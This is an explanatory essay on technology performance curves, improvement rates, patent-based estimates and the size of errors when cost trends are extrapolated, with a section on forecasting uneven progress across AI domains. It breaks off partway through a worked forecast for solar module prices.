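# What the record of technology performance curves implies for forecasting uneven AI progress

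## What is a performance curve, and what can it tell us about AI?

A performance curve tracks a technology's unit cost, or its performance on a fixed measure, over time. Researchers have collected these curves for aircraft, plastics, beer, computer memory and many other technologies, mostly in the hope of forecasting future cost or performance.

The curves can look very different, even within one industry. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, set three from electricity generation side by side. A watt of solar module capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars, a fall by a factor of about 2,330. The price of coal went nowhere. Over 150 years it moved up and down by a factor of three or so, and after inflation it ended up about where it had stood in 1890. Nuclear power, whose first commercial plant opened in 1956, became dearer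 by a factor of two or three. (These are not rival prices for the same good. The module price leaves out the rest of a solar installation, and the coal price leaves out the power station.)

Solar has kept getting cheaper since that comparison. Inside Climate News' *The Researcher Who Wrote the Book on How Solar Got Cheap* reports that the average module price has fallen 75 per cent since 2017, though PV Tech's *Solar PV LCOE ticks marginally upwards in 2025, reaching US$44/MWh* reports fairly stable prices between 2025 and early 2026.

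McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010), in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, point out that coal, unlike solar, is a traded commodity. If its price had a predictable trend, traders could make easy profits from it, and their trading would remove the trend. The cost of building coal-fired power stations behaved more like the cost of a technology. It fell from 1902 to 1970, rose until 1990, at least partly because of pollution controls, and then levelled off. The cost of coal-fired electricity therefore combines a construction cost that can improve with a fuel cost that only fluctuates, and the fuel cost eventually limits how far the total can fall. If half of a cost falls by 10 per cent a year (in logarithms, explained below) and the other half stays constant, then after twenty years the total has fallen by 43 per cent, and the constant half makes up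 88 per cent of what is left.

### Rates, logarithms and halving times

Two numbers summarise a performance curve. The improvement rate, also called the drift, is the average yearly change in the logarithm of cost or performance. The volatility is the standard deviation of those yearly changes. If a product costs $100, then $80, $76 and $57 in successive years, the natural logarithm of its cost changes by −0.22, −0.05 and −0.29. These changes average −0.19, so the improvement rate is 0.19 a year, and the volatility is 0.12.

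The logarithm is there because technologies tend to improve by proportions rather than fixed amounts. A fall from $100 to $50 and a fall from $2 to $1 are the same step on a logarithmic scale, and a cost that drops by the same percentage every year traces a straight line. Units also cancel, so we can compare yearly logarithmic changes in the cost of beer and transistors, even though it makes little sense to compare a dollar off a barrel with a dollar off a transistor. Logarithmic changes add up, so the improvement rate is the total change divided by the number of years. For solar modules from 1956 to 2013, that gives ln(2,330)/57, or about 0.14 a year.

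Over a short stretch of data, volatility matters as much as the rate. In Farmer and Lafond's table, solar modules have an improvement rate of 0.10 and a volatility of 0.15 over 34 years of records. If the yearly changes follow a bell curve, the price would rise in about one year in four even with no change in the long-run trend.

With the noise left out, a steady rate gives the generalised Moore's law, the rule that a technology's cost falls exponentially with time at a rate of its own:

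p(t) = p(0) · exp(μt)

Here p(0) is the starting cost, p(t) is the cost t years later, and μ is the drift. When the cost falls, μ is negative, and the improvement rate is its absolute value. The name comes from Gordon Moore of the chipmaker Intel. According to *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011), his original claim covered only the number of transistors per unit of chip area, which he expected in 1965 to double every year and in 1975 to double every two years. The generalised version keeps the exponential shape and lets each technology have its own μ.

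To turn a rate into a halving time, set p(t) equal to half of p(0) and solve for t:

halving time = ln 2 / improvement rate ≈ 0.693 / improvement rate

At a rate of 0.10 a year, the figure for solar modules, the cost halves in 6.9 years. At 0.84, the rate Farmer and Lafond found for DNA sequencing, it halves in about 10 months. For a measure that rises as the technology improves, the same formula gives the doubling time. Only small rates are close to ordinary percentages. A rate of 0.10 means a fall of 9.5 per cent a year, but 0.84 means a fall of 57 per cent. After ten years, a product improving at 0.10 costs 37 per cent of its old price, while one improving at 0.84 costs about 1/4,400 of it.

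Wright's law, also called the experience curve, replaces the calendar with production. Theodore Wright, an aerospace engineer, proposed it in 1936 from his work on the cost of aeroplanes. In the notation of Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, it reads:

y = B · x^(−w)

where y is the unit cost, x the total number of units ever made, and B and w constants for the technology. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w), so cost falls by a fixed percentage per doubling. The usual reading is "learning by doing": cumulative production stands in for accumulated effort, and people get better at making what they make a lot of.

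Solar modules are the standard example. Our World in Data's *Learning curves* gives their price as $106 a watt in 1976 and $0.38 in 2019, while installed capacity grew from 0.3 to 578,553 megawatts, which is almost 21 doublings. It puts the fall at about 20 per cent per doubling, the average across a number of studies. (Its own calculation from the endpoints arrives at 19 per cent, but by a slip that treats a price ratio as an exponent. Those endpoints actually imply about 24 per cent. A fall of 19 per cent, repeated 21 times, would have cut the price by a factor of roughly 90, and the real factor was 281.)

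When production grows exponentially, Wright's law and Moore's law predict the same path for costs, so distinguishing them requires a change in production's growth rate. Nagy and colleagues imagine a sudden acceleration in the growth of solar production. Wright's law predicts that costs would then fall faster, while Moore's law predicts that they would keep falling at the same rate. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) notes that a Moore's law forecast requires only the history of costs, whereas a Wright's law forecast also requires knowing future production. That favours Moore's law for a first look at AI, where the unit of production is not obvious.

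### The Performance Curve Database

Both laws are old, and for a long time people mostly illustrated them with favourable cases. In *Patterns of technological evolution*, a lecture at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico, Farmer (2009) asked whether technological improvement follows patterns, whether they can be used for forecasting, and what might cause them. He listed as forerunners Wright's 1936 study of aircraft manufacture and 1968 work by the Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy, that applied the same idea to costs across whole industries. He also asked on one slide, "How reliable are projections?" Answering that question requires many records, including unremarkable ones.

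Béla Nagy and his collaborators at the institute assembled those records in the online Performance Curve Database. They searched research articles, government reports and market research, with funding from the US National Science Foundation and some from Boeing. Jessika Trancik, one of the collaborators, told MIT News that "the data to test the hypotheses is hard to come by". For their 2013 study, they accepted a series only if its unit kept the same function and if it included both production figures and costs or prices for at least ten consecutive years. That left 62 technologies, with records of 10 to 39 years.

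Farmer and Lafond took most of their data from the same database, added a few series and dropped near-duplicates, leaving 66 technologies. Our World in Data's *The cost of 66 different technologies over time* (2023) republishes the data, which run from 1929 to 2013. The collection covers hardware, energy, food, consumer goods and DNA sequencing, but 43 of the 66 series are labelled "chemical". Many of the chemical series stop around 1972 because they come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published that year.

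The database includes technologies for which data were available, so it is not a random sample of human inventions. It leans towards technologies that lasted, because a product that failed in its third year leaves no ten-year price record. For their forecasting tests, Farmer and Lafond used only the 53 series with a statistically significant improvement, which excluded nuclear power and crude oil. That is a reasonable choice for studying technologies that improve, but it means the tests cannot show how often new technologies fail to improve.

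Units are another weakness. A kilowatt-hour is the same today as it was in 1950, but a television set is not, so the price per set misses improvements in the picture. Farmer and Lafond say that excluding every questionable case would have left them with little data. They argue that cleaner units would very likely have improved the forecasts, and that their results therefore understate how well such data can be used to forecast.

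People who forecast AI already draw on this work. The entry *Technological forecasting* on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers, calls Nagy's database "perhaps the most systematic attempt" at extrapolating from past data. Farmer now leads a programme at Oxford that, according to INET Oxford, will collect data on the energy transition and on the spread and performance of artificial intelligence.

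### From technologies to AI domains

With AI, we usually want to know what a system can do, which researchers have to measure with tests. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. An AI domain is a kind of task on which they measure AI systems, such as mathematics, software, computer use or driving.

AI systems do far better on some tasks than on others that people find no harder. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that people succeeded in 62 per cent of 13,405 recorded attempts on *ARC-AGI-2*, a benchmark of unfamiliar reasoning puzzles, with a median time of 2.2 minutes. The leading AI systems scored under 5 per cent when the benchmark came out in 2025. The same survey cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which found that robots succeeded at only 12 per cent of real household tasks while AI agents' scores on software benchmarks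 rose sharply.

The common word for this unevenness is "jagged". *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) traces the phrase "jagged intelligence" to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. The unevenness can be fine-grained. In a 2023 field experiment with management consultants, discussed in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), AI help improved work on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar. Even slightly rephrasing a request can change whether the model succeeds. A model's score in a domain is therefore an average over requests it handles well and requests it handles badly, and a performance curve for that domain plots that average.

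All of these are observations about level, meaning how good AI is in each domain at one date. Unevenness in rate is a separate matter, and it is the one that a forecast depends on. Write r_A and r_B for the improvement rates of two domains, and D for the gap between the logarithms of their performance today. Then

gap after t years = D + (r_A − r_B) · t

If the rates are equal, the gap never changes. For example, if performance doubles every year in both domains and A is eight times ahead, B reaches A's present level in three years and stays three years behind for as long as the trends hold. If B instead doubles only every two years, it takes six years to reach A's present level. By then A is 64 times ahead, and B needs another twelve years to reach A's new level. If B improves faster than A, it catches up after a time equal to the gap divided by the difference in rates.

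A single measurement can't show how fast a technology is improving. Solar cells in 1958 were so expensive that their first practical use was to power a satellite, Vanguard I, and no one could have told from that price how fast it would fall. Similarly, the 12 per cent figure for household robots is consistent with robots not improving, staying a constant few years behind software, or catching up with it.

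Telling them apart requires repeated measurements on a scale on which a rate of change is meaningful. Raw benchmark scores are poorly suited to this because they stop at 100 per cent. One alternative is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds with a stated probability (usually 50 per cent). Another is the capability index, a single score for each model that statisticians estimate from its results on many benchmarks.

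Do AI domains have their own trends, as solar modules and coal do, or do they mostly share one? And can the technology record help forecast progress in those domains, for instance by showing how far off a forecast is likely to be when it extends a trend measured over a few years?

Farmer and Lafond could pool 53 technologies because they assumed that all of them follow the same kind of random process, each with its own drift and volatility. Nagy and colleagues likewise treat each technology as one draw from a larger population. Mathematics, software and driving may not be separate draws in this sense. A brewery and a transistor factory have little to do with each other, but a single AI model may both do mathematics and write software. If one improvement to the model raises its scores in both, the two curves contain less independent evidence than two curves from the database would, and their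 forecast errors will tend to be correlated.

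## How widely do improvement rates differ between technologies?

Most technologies improve slowly, and a few improve very fast. Of the 66 in Farmer and Lafond's collection, 53 became cheaper at a statistically significant rate. Their median improvement rate is 0.07 a year, which halves a cost in about ten years, and 48 of the 53 have rates between 0.01 and 0.12. The other five are much faster: laser diodes at 0.36, DRAM (the working memory of computers) at 0.45, transistors at 0.50, hard disks at 0.58 and DNA sequencing at 0.84.

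The mean improvement rate is 0.11 a year, but 47 of the 53 technologies improved more slowly than that. The five fastest account for almost half of the sum of all the rates, which pulls the mean well above the typical rate. Rates also differ by industry. All four computer hardware series are among the five fastest, while no chemical improved faster than 0.12 a year and no energy technology improved faster than solar modules, at 0.10.

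Some of the spread inside the slow group is noise. The standard error of an estimated rate is roughly the volatility divided by the square root of the number of yearly changes. Methanol, with 16 years of prices and a volatility of 0.14, has a rate of 0.08 and a standard error of about 0.04, so its true rate could be almost anywhere in the slow group's range. By the same formula, chance accounts for about half of the variance in rates among the 48 slow technologies, and more if good and bad years tend to come in runs, as Farmer and Lafond found. Chance cannot explain the fast group. Hard disks, for example, have a rate of 0.58 and a standard error of 0.07.

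### Measuring performance instead of cost

Christopher Magee, an engineer at MIT, and his colleagues assembled a second set of records, which track performance as well as cost. *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data* (Benson and Magee, 2015) describes how they choose a "functional performance metric" for each technology and fit an exponential curve to its values over time. The metric, such as watts per dollar for solar cells, measures the technology's basic function and includes the things that affect a buyer's decision. *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (Magee, Basnet and colleagues, 2014) applied this method to 28 technologies and found a good fit for every one.

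Triulzi and Magee (2020) published the data in *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains*, adding permanent magnets and hybrid corn. The rates run from 0.012 a year for hybrid corn to 0.651 for optical telecommunications, with a median of 0.15, about twice the median in the cost data. Eleven of the 30 technologies fall between 0.12 and 0.36, the range in which Farmer and Lafond's list has none. That gap therefore looks like an accident of which technologies were on their list. The rates are better described as a single skewed distribution, with many technologies at the slow end and fewer towards the fast end, than as two separate groups.

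The higher median comes partly from the choice of technologies, since Magee's group included many from imaging, data storage and telecommunications, and probably partly from the metrics. The metric for industrial 3D printing, for example, multiplies printing speed by build volume, then divides by layer thickness, machine size and cost. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the rate for the whole metric is the sum of the rates for its parts. If speed rises at a logarithmic rate of 0.1 a year and cost falls at the same rate, speed per dollar improves at a rate of 0.2. Adding improving parts to a metric therefore raises its rate, even for the same machines.

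Four technologies appear in both collections in some form. For solar the two rates agree (0.10 for cost, 0.095 for watts per dollar). The others differ more, with Farmer and Lafond's rate given first: 0.04 and 0.092 for wind turbines, 0.58 and 0.319 for magnetic storage, and 0.84 and 0.293 for DNA sequencing. The comparison is imperfect because the wind costs are Danish, Triulzi and Magee measure magnetic storage by density where Farmer and Lafond use cost, and Triulzi and Magee's sequencing record stops in 2004. Still, anyone who quotes a single improvement rate for a technology should expect another reasonable measure or period to change it by a factor of two or three.

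Triulzi and Magee also fitted their curves only to record-breaking values. This suits questions about a technology's frontier, but it leaves out years without a new record. Some of the datasets are also small, with only five points each for 3D printing and fuel cells.

### Inferring rates from patents

Neither collection covers more than a few dozen technologies. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, tried to cover nearly all technologies by estimating improvement rates from patents. The idea is that a field improves faster when many chains of patent citations pass through its inventions, possibly because such a field benefits more from advances elsewhere. The method has five steps.

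1. Sort patents into technologies. The US patent office used to file each patent under both a US and an international classification. Singh and colleagues treat the overlap of a US class and an international class as a candidate technology. For example, 20,575 patents belong to both the US class for internal-combustion engines and the matching international one. They discard overlaps smaller than chance would produce, assign each patent to its largest overlap, and keep those with at least 100 patents. This leaves 1,757 technologies, which contain 97 per cent of the 5.1 million patents granted between 1976 and 2015.
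2. Measure each patent's centrality, which is how often it lies on a chain of citations connecting two other patents.
3. Correct for citation habits, which vary between fields and over time. The researchers shuffle the citations a thousand times, keeping the number and age of each patent's citations fixed, and compare the patent's real centrality with its centrality in the shuffled networks. They then rank it against patents of the same year, which gives a score between 0 and 1.
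4. Average the scores of all the patents in a technology. Call the result X.
5. Convert X into a rate, using an equation fitted to the 30 technologies whose rates Magee's group had measured.

The equation has the form

estimated rate = exp(a + b·X + σ²/2)

where a and b are constants from the fit, σ is the standard deviation of the fit's errors, and the last term corrects for converting logarithms back into rates. Because of the exponential, small differences in centrality matter a lot. In the version that Triulzi and Magee tabulate, a technology whose average score is 0.1 higher gets an estimated rate about 85 per cent higher.

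Triulzi, Alstott and Magee (2020), in *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data*, validated the approach on those 30 technologies. They repeatedly drew half of them at random, fitted the equation to that half and predicted the rates of the other half. They also varied the year in which the patent data ended. Centrality was the most reliable predictor they tried and accounted for 64 per cent of the variance in improvement rates. Benson and Magee's earlier predictor, built on how many citations patents receive in their first three years, had a correlation of 0.76 with the measured rates, which corresponds to 58 per cent. (The 2020 validation favoured the centrality of the patents that a technology cites. Singh and colleagues use the centrality of the technology's own patents, which they describe as strongly correlated with it.)

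The estimate for any single technology is rough. Triulzi and Magee list measured and estimated rates for 30 technologies, and 21 of the estimates are within a factor of two of the measured rate. The estimate for hybrid corn is four times the measured rate, and the one for genome sequencing is less than half. They fitted the equation to the same 30 technologies, so errors on new ones are likely to be larger.

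The 1,757 estimates again show that most technologies improve slowly and a few improve much faster. In the preprint, rates run from 1.9 per cent a year, for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment, to 228.8 per cent for network management software. The mean is 19 per cent, but over 60 per cent of technologies improve by less than 12.5 per cent a year, and 82.7 per cent by less than 25 per cent. In the published version, rates run from 2 to 216 per cent, a different software technology is the fastest, and more than 80 per cent of technologies are still below 25 per cent, according to MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change*. Supply Side Liberal's *What the Typical Rate of Improvement in Various Technologies Means* (2021), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, also gives a mean of 19 per cent and puts robotics very close to it, at 18.5 per cent.

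| Source | Technologies | Basis of the rates | Range (per year) | Median | Share below 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer and Lafond | 53 | Unit cost | 0.01 to 0.84 | 0.07 | 91% |
| Triulzi and Magee | 30 | Functional performance | 0.012 to 0.651 | 0.15 | 60% |
| Singh and colleagues, preprint | 1,757 | Patent centrality | 0.019 to 2.288 | under 0.125 | 83% |

Singh and colleagues note that their distribution resembles Farmer and Lafond's, and take this as some evidence that the method works. This is weak evidence, because an exponential stretches high values much more than low ones and so tends to produce a long tail of fast rates from almost any set of centrality scores. They did check that the scores differ from those of random groups of patents, which rules out the worst version of this problem.

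The highest estimates are the most doubtful. The top twenty are all for technologies related to software, but Singh and colleagues fitted their equation to 30 technologies that included no software, and the fastest of the 30 improved at 0.651 a year. Estimates above 1 therefore extrapolate well beyond the measured rates. As a logarithmic rate, 2.288 would mean nearly a tenfold improvement every year. For electronic computation, which has the most central patents of the 30, the equation gives 1.02 a year, while the measured rate is 0.33. Singh and colleagues also note that their software estimates exceed the observed rates for many algorithms. Software may well be the fastest-improving field, but these estimates are a poor guide to how much faster it improves.

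The share of slow technologies also depends on how finely one divides them. Singh and colleagues count semiconductor devices, with 233,828 patents, as one technology, and candles, with 124 patents, as another. Among their 50 largest technologies, which hold 39 per cent of all patents, the median improvement rate is 23 per cent, and only 27 of the 50 have rates below 25 per cent. Most technologies improve slowly if each counts equally, but this is less true of those with the most patents.

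### Faster technologies are also more volatile

In Farmer and Lafond's data, technologies that improve faster also have larger swings from year to year. With K for volatility, the line that fits best is

K = 0.02 + 0.76 × improvement rate

with an R² of 0.87, which means that the line accounts for 87 per cent of the variation in volatility. They also fitted a curve in which volatility grows as the rate to the power 0.72. On that curve, a technology that improves ten times as fast is about five times as volatile.

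Technologies that improve faster have larger yearly swings in cost, but not more frequent cost increases. On the fitted line, a technology improving at 0.07 a year has a volatility of 0.073, and if the yearly changes follow a bell curve, its cost rises in about one year in six. At 0.50 a year, the volatility is 0.40 and the cost rises in about one year in ten. The faster technology still has a wider range of possible future costs, so forecast errors tend to be larger.

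Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect this link beforehand and offered two possible interpretations. One is a trade-off between risk and return, as in finance. Research that could bring large gains is also more likely to disappoint, so a field that pursues it improves faster on average but less steadily. The other is that faster improvement amplifies fluctuations. Suppose a technology improves by 0.2 every second year and not at all in between. Its average rate is 0.1 and its volatility is also 0.1. If the jumps were twice as large, both numbers would double.

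Some evidence suggests that progress comes in jumps, at least in electronics. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) used 1.74 million product records from two distributors' catalogues to follow 29 capabilities of electronic components, such as the clock speed of memory chips. For each capability, it tracked the level reached by the best 1 per cent of products and counted an advance whenever that level improved by more than about 26 per cent between observations. Bursts of advances lasted only one year in 78 per cent of cases. In three-year windows that began with an advance, 79 per cent of the improvement on average came in the first year, compared with the third that steady progress would give. The 79 per cent figure overstates the unevenness, because windows chosen to start with a large gain will usually have a large share of their improvement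 in the first year. Still, the bursts are short enough to make the amplification explanation plausible.

The link between improvement rate and volatility is weaker than an R² of 0.87 suggests, because the significance test helped to create it. The test compares a technology's rate with its volatility, so it removes technologies that improved slowly and erratically, such as corn (rate 0.02, volatility 0.17) and Brazilian ethanol (0.05 and 0.22). These would sit far above the fitted line. When all 66 technologies from Farmer and Lafond's table are included, R² falls to 0.72. When the five fast technologies are then removed, the correlation among the remaining 61 disappears. Nuclear power, which was volatile and became more expensive, accounts for much of this, but R² is only 0.10 even without it. The five fast technologies were therefore all volatile, while the slow ones varied from steady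 to erratic.

### How biased is the sample?

Farmer and Lafond's collection of technologies is not a random sample, but readers can use their table to check how much some of the collection's peculiarities distort the spread of improvement rates.

Including the 13 technologies that failed the significance test lowers the median improvement rate only slightly, from 0.07 to 0.06, and the mean from 0.11 to 0.09. Some of the 13 did improve. Brazilian ethanol's estimated rate of 0.05 is five times that of sodium, which passed the test because its price was so steady. Only crude oil and nuclear power have estimates that clearly show worsening, and only nuclear power's is large, at 0.13 a year.

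The large number of chemicals in the data matters more. Chemicals make up 39 of the 53 improving technologies. Their median rate is 0.07 and that of the other 14 is 0.075, so including them hardly changes the typical rate. But it does change the share of technologies that are fast, which is 9 per cent (five of 53) with the chemicals and 36 per cent (five of 14) without them. The data therefore give a fairly solid estimate of how fast a typical technology improves, but almost no indication of what fraction improve very fast.

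Many chemical records end just before the 1973 oil shock raised the cost of the raw materials for plastics, which makes their early end harder to correct for. Longer records would probably show slower improvement for some of these chemicals.

Unrecorded gains in quality, as with television sets, make progress look slower than it was. Farmer and Lafond mention a related problem with electricity, where making power stations cleaner and safer raised their cost, so part of the improvement appears in the data as a price rise. The shortage of failed technologies in the data probably has the opposite effect, and the table alone is not enough to work out the net effect.

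Patents avoid some of these problems, because a patent exists whether or not anyone tracked prices, but patent data have gaps too. Benson and Magee note that companies keep some inventions secret and that others do not qualify for a patent. Singh and colleagues left out technologies with fewer than 100 patents, which they concede may include important new ones. The conversion from centrality to rates is also still based on 30 technologies that Magee's group chose because long performance records existed. Supply Side Liberal suggests testing the predictions directly by drawing a random sample from the 1,757 technologies, measuring their progress in detail, and comparing the results with the predictions. Including several kinds of software in the sample would be especially useful, because software has the highest estimated rates and the fewest measurements.

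## How large are the errors when a past trend is extended?

Farmer and Lafond derived a formula for the likely size of the error when a price trend is extended, and checked it against thousands of forecasts made from past data. For a technology as volatile as solar modules, with only five yearly changes on record, the formula gives a typical error of about 60 per cent after five years and a factor of four or five after twenty years. The actual errors they found were even larger.

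### Cost as a random walk

Their model adds chance to the generalised Moore's law. Let y(t) be the logarithm of a technology's cost in year t. Each year it changes by the drift μ plus a random shock n(t):

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

The shocks are independent of one another and follow a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation K, the volatility. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift, and Farmer and Lafond apply it to every technology.

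The more common approach is to fit a straight line to the logarithms of past costs and treat each departure from the line as temporary noise. The two models differ in their predictions after a surprise. Suppose the log of a cost has been falling by 0.10 a year when a shortage pushes it 0.20 above its trend line. A forecaster who uses the trend line expects a fall of 0.30 next year, with 0.10 from ordinary progress and 0.20 from the return to the line. Under the random walk, the shortage has raised the cost permanently, so the expected fall is 0.10 from the new level.

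In the random walk model, shocks accumulate, so forecasts become less certain the further ahead they reach. With a fitted line whose slope is known exactly, a forecast for twenty years ahead would instead be as accurate as one for next year, which is hard to believe of any technology.

For the product whose price fell from $100 to $80, $76 and $57, a line fitted to the logarithms of the four prices passes through about $59 in the last year and predicts $49.70 for the next. The random walk instead starts from the actual last price, $57, and predicts $47.30.

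To estimate the drift from m past yearly changes, Farmer and Lafond take their average:

estimated μ = [y(t) − y(t−m)] / m

The prices between the first and last affect the estimated volatility but not the estimated rate, so an unusual price at either end of the record changes the slope of the whole forecast. If the product above had started at $90 instead of $100, its estimated improvement rate would be 0.15 a year instead of 0.19.

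Most of the cost records are too short for the usual statistical tests to distinguish the two models. Farmer and Lafond prefer the random walk because it forecast better on average, especially over short spans.

### Two sources of error

A forecast for τ years ahead starts from today's log cost and adds τ times the estimated drift. What actually happens is today's log cost, plus τ times the true drift, plus τ new shocks. Subtracting one from the other gives the forecast error:

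error = τ · (true μ − estimated μ) + n(t+1) + … + n(t+τ)

Each new shock has variance K², and the variances of independent shocks add up, so together they contribute τK². The estimated drift is an average of m changes, which gives it a variance of K²/m. The forecast multiplies any mistake in the drift by τ, and this multiplies the variance by τ², to τ²K²/m. Past shocks caused the mistake in the drift and future shocks cause the rest, so the two are independent and their variances also add:

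error variance = K² · (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from accumulated shocks, and the τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated rate. The rate error's share of the variance is τ/(τ + m), which grows with the forecast span and reaches half when the span is as long as the record. If a five-year trend is extended by twenty years, error in the estimated rate accounts for 80 per cent of the error variance. A longer record would reduce that part, but not the part due to accumulated shocks.

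The table applies the formula to a technology with a volatility of 0.15. An error factor of 1.61 means that, with an error of one standard deviation, the actual cost is either the forecast multiplied by 1.61 or the forecast divided by 1.61. About one error in three would be larger.

| Forecast span | Error factor, 5 past changes | Error factor, 33 past changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.18 | 1.16 |
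| 5 years | 1.61 | 1.43 |
| 10 years | 2.27 | 1.72 |
| 20 years | 4.48 | 2.34 |

For next year's cost, a long record is hardly better than a short one. Over twenty years it roughly halves the error factor.

The formula also shows how much the higher volatility of fast-improving technologies matters. With the volatilities on Farmer and Lafond's fitted line, a five-year forecast from five past changes has an error factor of 1.26 at an improvement rate of 0.07 and 3.5 at a rate of 0.50. Dividing the logarithmic error by the improvement rate gives roughly how many years earlier or later than forecast a technology reaches a given cost. This timing error is 3.3 years for the slow technology and 2.5 years for the fast one. A forecast for a fast technology can therefore be badly wrong about the cost in a particular year and still be reasonably good about when the technology will reach a particular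 cost.

The formula assumes that the forecaster knows K, but in practice the forecaster has to estimate it from the same short record. If the years in that record happen to be unusually quiet, the forecaster will expect errors that are too small. Errors divided by their predicted standard deviations therefore follow a Student t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, which looks like a bell curve with fatter tails. With five past changes, about 12 per cent of errors should be larger than two predicted standard deviations, compared with 5 per cent on a bell curve. The expected squared error, in units of the estimated variance, also rises by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 2 for five changes and 1.07 for 33.

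### Hindcasts for 53 technologies

To test this, Farmer and Lafond went back to a past year in each record, estimated the drift and volatility from the five yearly changes leading up to it, and forecast the cost for every later year in the record. They then moved forward one year at a time and repeated the process. The 34 years of solar prices yield 406 forecasts, and the 53 improving technologies together yield 8,212. The main results use the 6,391 forecasts that reach no more than 20 years ahead.

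Farmer and Lafond chose a very short record of five changes because it leaves more years to forecast, but they say it is not the best choice for an actual forecast. With longer records of up to 16 changes, the errors shrank about as much as the model predicts.

The raw errors are not comparable. Hard disks swing far more than sodium, and a forecast for fifteen years ahead naturally misses by more than a forecast for next year. Dividing each error by its predicted standard deviation removes both differences. If the model is right, the rescaled errors for every technology and every forecast span should follow the same Student distribution, and a hundred errors from chemicals become informative about transistors. (*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* later used the same formula and rescaling to compare this model with Wright's law.)

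Mean squared errors grew with the forecast span in the way the formula predicts, but at every span they were about twice as large as the simple model predicts. Farmer and Lafond had thought it plausible that errors would grow faster than in a random walk, because the conditions behind technological change themselves change, but the data did not strongly support this.

### Correlated shocks

Farmer and Lafond attribute the extra error to shocks that spill over from one year into the next. In the extended model, the change in log cost is

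y(t) − y(t−1) = μ + v(t) + θ · v(t−1)

where v(t) is this year's new shock and θ is the fraction of last year's shock that arrives a year late. With θ = 0.63, a shock that raises log cost by 0.10 this year raises it by another 0.063 next year. Neighbouring yearly changes then have a correlation of 0.45, which is why good and bad years come in runs.

If σ² is the variance of v, a single yearly change has variance (1 + θ²)σ², or 1.40σ². But each shock eventually moves the cost by 1 + θ times its original size, so over a long span the variance grows by (1 + θ)²σ² a year, or 2.66σ². Someone who measures volatility from single years and assumes that the shocks are independent will therefore underestimate the long-run variance by a factor of 1.9. The full formula, with K² again the variance of a yearly change, is

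error variance = K² / (1 + θ²) · [−2θ + (1 + 2(m−1)θ/m + θ²) · (τ + τ²/m)]

With θ = 0, this formula reduces to the earlier one. It is only approximate when the forecaster has to estimate K from a short record, so Farmer and Lafond used simulations for the hindcasts. They created artificial cost records with the same lengths, drifts and volatilities as the real ones, made the same forecasts on them, and repeated this thousands of times. The simulations also accounted for overlap between forecasts. Solar price forecasts made in 1990 and 1991 share most of their past data and most of the years they predict, so the 6,391 forecasts amount to far fewer than 6,391 independent tests.

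With θ = 0.63, the simulated errors matched the real ones well at nearly all spans up to 20 years. They were a little too small at one and two years, but chance could explain the difference. The rescaled errors were also close to the Student distribution. In 16 to 21 per cent of simulations, depending on how distance was measured, the simulated data were at least as far from that distribution as the real data. Farmer and Lafond firmly rejected θ = 0.

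This is a good result for such a simple model, but they chose θ = 0.63 because it made the errors match. When they estimated θ separately for each technology and left out eight estimates at the extremes of 1 or −1, the average was only 0.27. The weighted average was 0.25, and simulations with that value produced errors that were too small.

Even the lower figure may mostly reflect how the data were recorded. Many of the records give average costs over a year, and the economist Holbrook Working showed in 1960 that averaging a random walk makes neighbouring changes look correlated. With many prices in each average, the correlation approaches one quarter, which corresponds to a θ of 0.27. Averaging alone could therefore explain the typical estimate for individual technologies. The gap between that estimate and 0.63 could come from true correlation that short records fail to reveal, differences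 in θ between technologies, or improvement rates that change over time. I would not put much weight on the idea that shocks arrive late, and Farmer and Lafond think a single θ for all technologies is probably wrong. It is safer to treat 0.63 as a correction that makes the forecast ranges about as wide as past errors suggest they should be.

The correction affects the width of the range much more than its centre. Farmer and Lafond also tried using θ to improve the forecasts themselves, but this reduced the mean squared error by only a few per cent, even for forecasts one year ahead.

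### Long forecasts rest on few records

The hindcasts overestimated and underestimated costs about equally up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, costs tended to end up slightly higher than forecast, but there is much less evidence for these longer forecasts. Judging by the record lengths in Farmer and Lafond's table, only 20 of the 53 technologies have enough data to test a 12-year forecast, and only nine have enough to test a 20-year one.

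One of the nine is American milk, whose 79-year record is almost twice as long as any other. It supplies about a fifth of the 6,391 forecasts and 54 of the 121 that reach exactly 20 years ahead. To check whether this kind of imbalance mattered, Farmer and Lafond gave every technology equal weight and, in a separate test, dropped a random half of the technologies 10,000 times. Neither check changed the results qualitatively. This is reassuring about the overall pattern, but it can't make up for the lack of long records. The mild optimism beyond 11 years could be a general feature of technology or specific to these 20 products.

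The choice of technologies probably also makes the method look more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond used each technology's complete record to decide whether it was improving, which a forecaster in the past could not have done. A technology that became cheaper for ten years and then more expensive for ten might fail their significance test, and the results would then omit its large forecast errors. The hindcasts do include errors caused by sudden changes of trend within the 53 remaining records.

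### A forecast for solar modules

Farmer and Lafond then applied the method to solar modules, starting from the 2013 price of $0.82 a watt. They estimated an improvement rate of 0.10 and a volatility of 0.15 from 33 yearly changes in the record. A forecast for 2030 extends 17 years from the starting price.

The median forecast needs only the rate:

0.82 · exp(−0.10 × 17) = 0.82 × 0.183 ≈ $0.15 a watt, in 2013 dollars

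For the range around it, start with the simple part of the variance formula:

τ + τ²/m = 17 + 289/33 = 25.8

Then allow for correlated shocks with θ = 0.63:

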